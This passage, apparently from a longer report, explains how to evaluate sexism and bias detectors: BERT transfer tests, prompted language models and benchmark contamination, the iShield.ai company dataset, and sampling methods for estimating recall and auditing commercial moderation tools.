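| 0.10 | 16.8% | 3.6% | 48 |

The first row would mean little or no loss of skill. A detector with those error rates would have an accuracy of 0.81 on a balanced test set, although Reaj and colleagues don't state the class balance of theirs. The error rates are also roughly similar to those of Zhang and colleagues' BERT on CORGI-PM. The last row would mean that the detector had become nearly useless at finding bias. Nobody labelled the unflagged comments, so the results can't show which row is closer to the truth. Labelling 300 of them would probably be enough to distinguish the first row from the last.

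A difference in definition could also explain the low precision. The researchers translated 100 biased sentences from CORGI-PM into Bengali, and one researcher judged that only 33 were still biased and made sense in a Bangladeshi context, compared with 24 of 100 biased sentences from an English dataset. By this researcher's standard, a detector that reproduced the Chinese labels perfectly might still be wrong about most of the sentences it flagged. Machine translation may have removed some of the bias, so the figures don't measure cultural differences alone.

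A second detector had a similar problem. The team trained it to rate bias using 1,000 Bengali texts generated by GPT-3.5, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with the labels in validation. But only 21 of the 100 YouTube comments it rated most biased were biased. If 2.6% of all the comments were biased, that would still be about eight times as many as random picking would find.

### Prompted language models

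A large language model can classify texts from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning on a sexism dataset. Its user can also change the definition of sexism by rewriting the prompt, while a detector like BERT needs new labels and retraining.

Alajmi and Pergola tested several models on both EDOS and the EXIST 2025 tweets, using the same one-line instruction to classify a text as sexist or not sexist. The table shows macro F1, with the researchers' own trained system in the last row.

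| Model | EDOS | EXIST 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.619 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.642 | 0.715 |
| Cogito 70B | 0.611 | 0.735 |
| Trained system | 0.921 | 0.839 |

GPT-5.2 did about equally well on both datasets, while the other three prompted models scored 7 to 12 points lower on EDOS. The trained system did better on EDOS, so EDOS is not simply the harder dataset. Its many hostile but non-sexist posts may mislead a model given only the word "sexist", whereas the trained system was trained on thousands of such posts with labels. The proportion of sexist posts also differs between the two datasets, which affects macro F1.

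Rewriting the prompt is an unusually direct way to measure how much the definition matters, because the model, texts and labels stay the same. EXIST counts a tweet as sexist even if it only describes or criticises sexism, which the word "sexist" alone does not suggest. Alajmi and Pergola tried six prompts that asked Llama 3.3 to answer as a linguist, a psychologist and so on. Expanding the descriptions of these roles raised the average score on ICM, EXIST's official measure, by less than 0.02. Adding the formal definition of sexism then raised it from 0.453 to 0.570.

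The same definition would cause errors on *MuSeD* (De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues, 2025), which labels 400 Spanish-language videos from TikTok and BitChute under a rule that someone reporting or denouncing sexism is not being sexist. No single prompt can follow both that definition and this rule. *MuSeD* also includes discrimination against gay and transgender people, which many sexism datasets leave out. Prompted models could identify explicit sexism but had difficulty with stereotypes, on which the annotators also agreed less.

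*Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) found a similar pattern on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When given brief definitions and no examples, every model did well on neutral comments but poorly on several types of sexism and misogyny, including victim blaming and attempts to discredit someone. These types were also rarer, which lowers F1 even when the error rates are the same.

*What Majority Labels Hide* reports a more encouraging result. GPT-5.6 Terra, which wasn't trained on the Arabic dataset, had a macro F1 fairly close to those of smaller models that were. It tended to flag harmless comments about gender. Giving it the annotators' definition reduced these false positives but didn't eliminate them, so the missing definition wasn't their only cause.

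### Models that may have read the test

In a frozen-model transfer test, the model must not have trained on the new dataset. Researchers who fine-tune a BERT model themselves can at least make sure that it hasn't trained on the dataset's labels. They usually can't be sure about a commercial language model, because its maker doesn't publish the training data. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) calls this the hardest case. Researchers can look for signs of exposure, such as unusually high confidence in the exact wording of a test item, but these signs are often weak in current models.

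*WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a common-sense reasoning test, also describes degrees of exposure, from reading about a benchmark to seeing its items with their labels. Reading about the EDOS codebook gives a model roughly the information a user could put in a prompt, which does little harm to the test, but a model that has seen labelled EDOS entries might remember the answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites experiments showing that models memorise and use benchmark data from their training, especially if they are larger or have seen the data more often.

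GPT-5.2's score of 0.731 on EDOS gives little sign that it remembered most of the labels, since a model that had should come closer to the trained system's 0.921. But a single score can't show whether the model got a smaller benefit from having seen the dataset, and the next model may have seen more copies of it.

Editing sexist tweets to make them non-sexist helps reveal memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original label will get the edited version wrong. Samory and colleagues have published their edited messages, though, so a new test would need new edits. WinoGrande, the benchmark that *WinoWhat* examines, has private test labels.

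The safest option is to test a model on labels that are newer than the model. *What Majority Labels Hide* collected its comments between June and August 2026 and had people label them afterwards, so GPT-5.6 Terra is unlikely to have seen the labels. Later models won't have that advantage because the dataset is now public. A closed dataset, such as iShield.ai's second one, can keep it for longer, but outsiders can't check the labels.

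## What tests on company-owned text can show

Public datasets consist mostly of social media posts, but many buyers want to use a detector on other kinds of text. A company can test the detector on its own documents, which have the formats and topics the detector will process in use. Researchers call such a collection a proprietary corpus if outsiders can't access it. Unpublished labels are also unlikely to have leaked into a language model's training data.

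Bashar and colleagues list kinds of bias that may never appear in the tweets used to train a detector. A product description can stereotype its users, an online shop can make remarks about body shape, and a stock market report can assume that investors are of one gender. The Edinburgh researchers made a similar case for archives in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*. The argument is strongest for internal messages and reports, which outsiders never see, and weaker for job advertisements, which employers publish where anyone can collect them.

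### The iShield.ai dataset

iShield.ai sells software that looks for bias in company text. Its 2021 study with Queensland University of Technology is now mainly of historical interest, since current language models are far more capable than the one it tested. But the gaps in its evidence would matter just as much with a newer model.

The dataset has 57,424 sentences, of which 25,123 come from job descriptions and the rest from other company text. The company's annotators labelled 47% of the sentences as biased, including 36% for gender and 0.96% for age. The biased total also includes 1,553 "ambiguous" sentences, which don't convey their meaning clearly. The example given is an advertisement for a "smart candidate", which many readers would not call biased.

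Annotators labelled one sentence at a time, in batches of 150. This makes some gender labels hard to get right, because "he" might refer to a man named in the previous sentence. A panel of three people then checked the labels against the definitions, and corrected or removed sentences with conflicting labels. Removing sentences may have made the test easier, since detectors probably find those sentences hard too. Bashar and colleagues don't report how many they removed.

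Their detector was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text word by word and retains information from earlier words. They trained it first to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, then to do the same in unlabelled company text, and finally to classify the labelled sentences. They used 80% of the labelled sentences for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

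On the 5,743 test sentences, the detector reached an accuracy of 0.85 and a weighted F1 of 0.84, but its macro F1 was only 0.63, so it did much worse on at least some of the rare classes. Bashar and colleagues give no scores for individual classes, and quite different sets of scores would produce the same macro and weighted F1. The last two columns show two invented examples.

| Class | Sentences in the dataset | Expected in the test set | F1, first possibility | F1, second possibility |
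|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not biased | 30,293 | 3,030 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 20,690 | 2,069 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Race | 4,339 | 434 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ambiguous | 1,553 | 155 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Age | 549 | 55 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

A buyer therefore can't tell whether the detector is good or mediocre at finding gender bias, or whether it ever finds age bias. Even a published score for age would be imprecise. If the detector found half of about 55 age-biased sentences, its recall would have a margin of error of ±13 percentage points.

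The results are also weak evidence for the three-stage training. Without any pretraining, a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.84 and a macro F1 of 0.61 on the same sentences.

### A second test that involved retraining

Bashar and colleagues also say that they evaluated the trained model on independent data, a public collection of about 1,100 statements from *Automatic Detection of Sexist Statements Commonly Used at the Workplace* (Grosz and Conde-Cespedes, 2020). But they retrained the model on 80% of the statements and tested it on the remaining 20%, so the result supports the method rather than the detector that iShield.ai deployed.

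The two tasks also had different labels. The company's detector sorted text into five classes, while the statements are labelled only as sexist or neutral, so the researchers had to replace at least the detector's final layer.

The retrained model's accuracy on 228 test statements was 0.89, with a margin of error of about four points. The next best model scored 0.86, which means it classified about seven fewer statements correctly. Grosz and Conde-Cespedes had reported an F1 of 0.88 on their data, although they may have split it differently.

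Despite its name, this workplace dataset contains few workplace documents. About 55% of it comes from Waseem and Hovy's tweets, 25% from work-related quotes, and the rest from press quotes and submissions by students and staff. Grosz edited the tweets to sound more suitable for work, for example by replacing "Kat" with "she" and "u" with "you". He also selected the statements, which his co-author spot-checked. A good score on this dataset is weak evidence of how well a model would perform on job descriptions or internal reports.

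The company could have run a frozen-model transfer test by applying its existing detector, without retraining, to all 1,100 statements and counting each "gender" flag as a prediction of sexism. This would have taken very little work. The difference between the two definitions would have complicated the result, but the test would have evaluated the product itself.

### What outsiders cannot check

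Several facts that would help readers judge the main score of 0.85 are missing, and nobody outside the company can recover them from the data:

- **Sampling.** Bashar and colleagues don't say how they chose the sentences, or how many documents and employers these came from. The 36% rate for gender bias is far above the roughly 2% of Indian job advertisements in which Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found a stated gender preference. The definitions and units differ, so both figures could be right, but the company may also have sought out biased sentences.
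- **Agreement.** The three-person check came after labelling, and there is no figure for how often annotators agreed before it.
- **Duplicates.** Employers reuse sentences from one advertisement to the next, so copies of a training sentence may have ended up in the test set.
- **Shared documents.** Sentences from one document may have been on both sides of the split.
- **Pretraining text.** The unlabelled company text in the second training stage may have included the test sentences, without their labels.
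- **Later changes.** A footnote says that later versions of the dataset were "considerably modified". The published scores may therefore not describe the detector that customers went on to use.

The split could greatly affect the detector's score. Suppose a job advertisement has 20 sentences and the researchers assigned each sentence at random. On average, 16 would go into the training set and two into the test set, so the detector would have trained on neighbours of nearly every test sentence. It could then score well by recognising an employer's stock phrases, just as detectors could score well on Waseem and Hovy's tweets by recognising who wrote them.

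The same problem arises in face recognition when photographs of one person appear in both sets. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports that this overlap inflated accuracy by an order of magnitude at settings that allowed few false matches. That figure can't be applied to bias detection, but it shows why the researchers should have split the data by document, or preferably by employer.

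Keeping whole documents together removes the leak, but sentences from the same document are still not independent evidence. If a detector misreads an unusual job title, it may make the same mistake in ten sentences. The usual margin of error is then too narrow because it is calculated as if these were ten independent mistakes.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) show in *Beyond Point Estimates* that treating related samples as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. They tested a classifier of physical activities on smartphone recordings from 25 people, with hundreds of recordings per person. Its macro F1 was 0.774, and they wanted to know whether its true score was above 0.755. When they treated every recording as independent, the standard error was 0.004 and they could confidently conclude that it was. When they accounted for similarities between recordings from the same person,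 the standard error rose to 0.020 and the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion.

In their simulations, some 95% confidence intervals that ignored such grouping contained the true value less than 20% of the time. They recommend grouping data at the highest level at which the groups are independent. If an employer writes all its advertisements from a template, those advertisements therefore form a single group.

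A standard approximation is that the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of sentences per document and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors within a document. With 20 sentences per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The margin on an accuracy of 0.85 from 5,743 sentences would then be about 1.6 points instead of 0.9. It could be much wider if the text came from only a few very large employers.

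### Estimating how much a detector missed

A company can test a detector on its own text without labeling the whole collection. It can run the detector, then have people check a random sample of the flagged documents and another of the unflagged ones.

| | Documents | Checked | Biased among those checked | Estimated biased in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 9,400 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 94 |

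Precision is 40%, and recall is 240 / (240 + 94), or about 72%.

The recall estimate is much less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on four documents. Finding four biased documents in a sample of 400 unflagged ones is compatible with a true rate of about 0.27% to 2.5%. The detector could have missed as few as 26 biased documents or as many as 239, so its recall could be between about 50% and 90%. That range includes only the sampling error in the unflagged group. Sampling error in the flagged group and any mistakes by the people checking add more uncertainty.

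Lawyers have faced this problem for years because they use software to search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to check too few of the documents it left out. If they find nothing relevant there, their estimated recall is 100%. In the example above, a company that checked only 50 unflagged documents would have a 60% chance of finding no biased ones and could then report perfect recall.

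Small samples can also make recall estimates too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search has a true recall of 25%, but estimates based on 100 documents from each group average 31%. Webber therefore recommends publishing an interval for recall, and gives a method for calculating one that remains accurate when relevant documents are rare.

Even a sample that sounds large may measure recall imprecisely. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises sellers of legal search software for advertising samples with a "margin of error of ±5%". This usually means 385 randomly chosen documents. In the example above, such a sample would contain about 13 biased documents, so the margin of error for recall would be roughly 24 points.

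### Checking more of the uncertain documents

The company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by using the detector's scores to choose which documents to check. Suppose 900 of the 9,400 unflagged documents scored just below the cut-off and contain 80 of the 94 that the detector missed. Checking a random 200 of those 900 and a random 200 of the other 8,500 would estimate the number missed with a standard error of about 30, compared with about 47 for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need about 950 documents to match that.

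The company must then weight each group by its real size. If it pooled the 400 checked documents without weighting them, it would greatly overestimate how many biased documents the detector missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same error in samples that include extra examples of rare software defects.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests this approach on a central bank's notes from its conversations with firms. The researchers wanted to find paragraphs about wages, which most of the notes don't mention. In a simulation with a similar imbalance, they divided the texts into ten bands by score, drew 60 from each and repeated this 1,000 times. Recall averaged about 0.95 with both random and banded samples, but banding reduced its reported variability from 0.034 to 0.014. The variability of precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

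A more elaborate version also favours certain texts within each band. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, used scores such as the classifier's uncertainty to choose which cases to label. With 100 labels on a test of handwritten digits, their estimate had about a ninth of the squared error of random sampling. On another set of digits, the simpler method of favouring uncertain cases without bands did better.

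All these methods work best when the texts the detector misclassifies have intermediate scores. This may not hold for sexism. A detector might give backhanded compliments very low scores because they resemble sincere praise, leaving them scattered among thousands of harmless documents. The company should therefore check many low-scoring texts too.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, checked many reports to which its model gave a probability between 0.30 and 0.95, but only 25 of those below 0.30. Even if none of those 25 was a missed case, the true rate of missed cases in that group could still be about 11%. How much this matters depends on the size of the group, and readers can work it out from the sampling design and weights in the paper.

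Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who both work at Amazon, reveal much less about the proprietary dataset in their own experiments. They report 342,035 test cases, two classes and an accuracy of 99.56%, but not what the cases are or how common each class is. If the rarer class made up 0.44% of cases, a classifier that always chose the more common class would be just as accurate. These omissions matter little for their paper, which is about sampling, but a buyer could not use an accuracy figure like this to judge a detector.

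### Audits without the company's data

Outsiders can also test a commercial tool by sending it their own texts. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) tested four German tools this way. The tools assess whether the wording of a job advertisement is likely to appeal more to men or to women. All four draw on the same psychological research into masculine and feminine wording, but only one has a public word list.

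The researchers collected 160,246 advertisements and ran all four tools on 86,132 of them. All four gave the same label (feminine, masculine or neutral) to only 11.6% of those. If each tool had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, all four would have matched on about 5%. FührMINT, the tool with the public list, labelled 74% of these advertisements feminine, while two commercial tools, BetterAds and 100W, each labelled about 82% masculine.

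The tools disagreed partly because their word lists differ. For example, FührMINT and 100W treat "Teamfähigkeit" (ability to work in a team) as feminine, while BetterAds treats it as masculine. The cut-offs also mattered. When the researchers applied one simple scoring rule to the words each tool had found, at least half of the advertisements that 100W had labelled masculine came out as feminine.

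The audit shows that the tools can't all be right, but it can't show which one is, because no dataset records how these advertisements affected real applicants. The audit would also be hard to repeat in full, since the fourth tool, Stafff, went off the market during the study.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and compared the results with the labels in four public datasets of hateful and harmless text. The services were better at judging text about women than text about most other groups. But on one dataset of online comments, AUROC for text about women ranged from 0.61 for Google's service to 0.95 for Amazon's, so the choice of service could matter a lot.

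Their results also show why a single error rate is not enough. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Its AUROC there was 0.83, which suggests a lower cut-off would have caught many more of the hateful ones.

These results come from public text, half of it hateful, so they don't show what share of flags would be correct inside a company. The developers may also have trained their services on some of the same datasets. Three of the five services had not disclosed the date of their model, and any of the five could change its model without telling users. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their three experiments a few months later and got consistent results, but that was in 2024.

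An outside audit and a test on closed text therefore complement each other. The company's test uses the right documents, which the audit lacks, but readers have to trust the company's account of them, whereas they can check the audit themselves.

### What an owner can publish

A company can keep its documents private and still publish most of what readers need to judge a test:

- the full codebook, with invented examples in place of real sentences
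- where the documents came from, their dates, how the company chose them, and how many employers, documents and sentences there are
- how many people labelled each text, and a table of their answers before anyone settled disagreements
- how it removed duplicates, and whether it split the data by sentence, document or employer
- a confusion matrix for all classes
- for a test on flagged and unflagged documents, the size of each group, the number checked and the number found to be biased
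- margins of error that allow for sentences from the same document or employer
- the version of the detector, its cut-off and the date of the test
- the same version's score on a public dataset, with no retraining

None of this reveals any of the original text, although a company may need to merge very small groups to protect the people in them. For the iShield.ai study, the confusion matrix alone would have shown how well the detector found gender and age bias in the test set.

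Readers would still have to trust the labels. A company could let a few outside experts relabel a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often their labels matched the originals. The experts shouldn't see the detector's output, which might influence them. The face recognition researchers took a similar precaution by hiding the system's similarity scores from the people who checked its matches.
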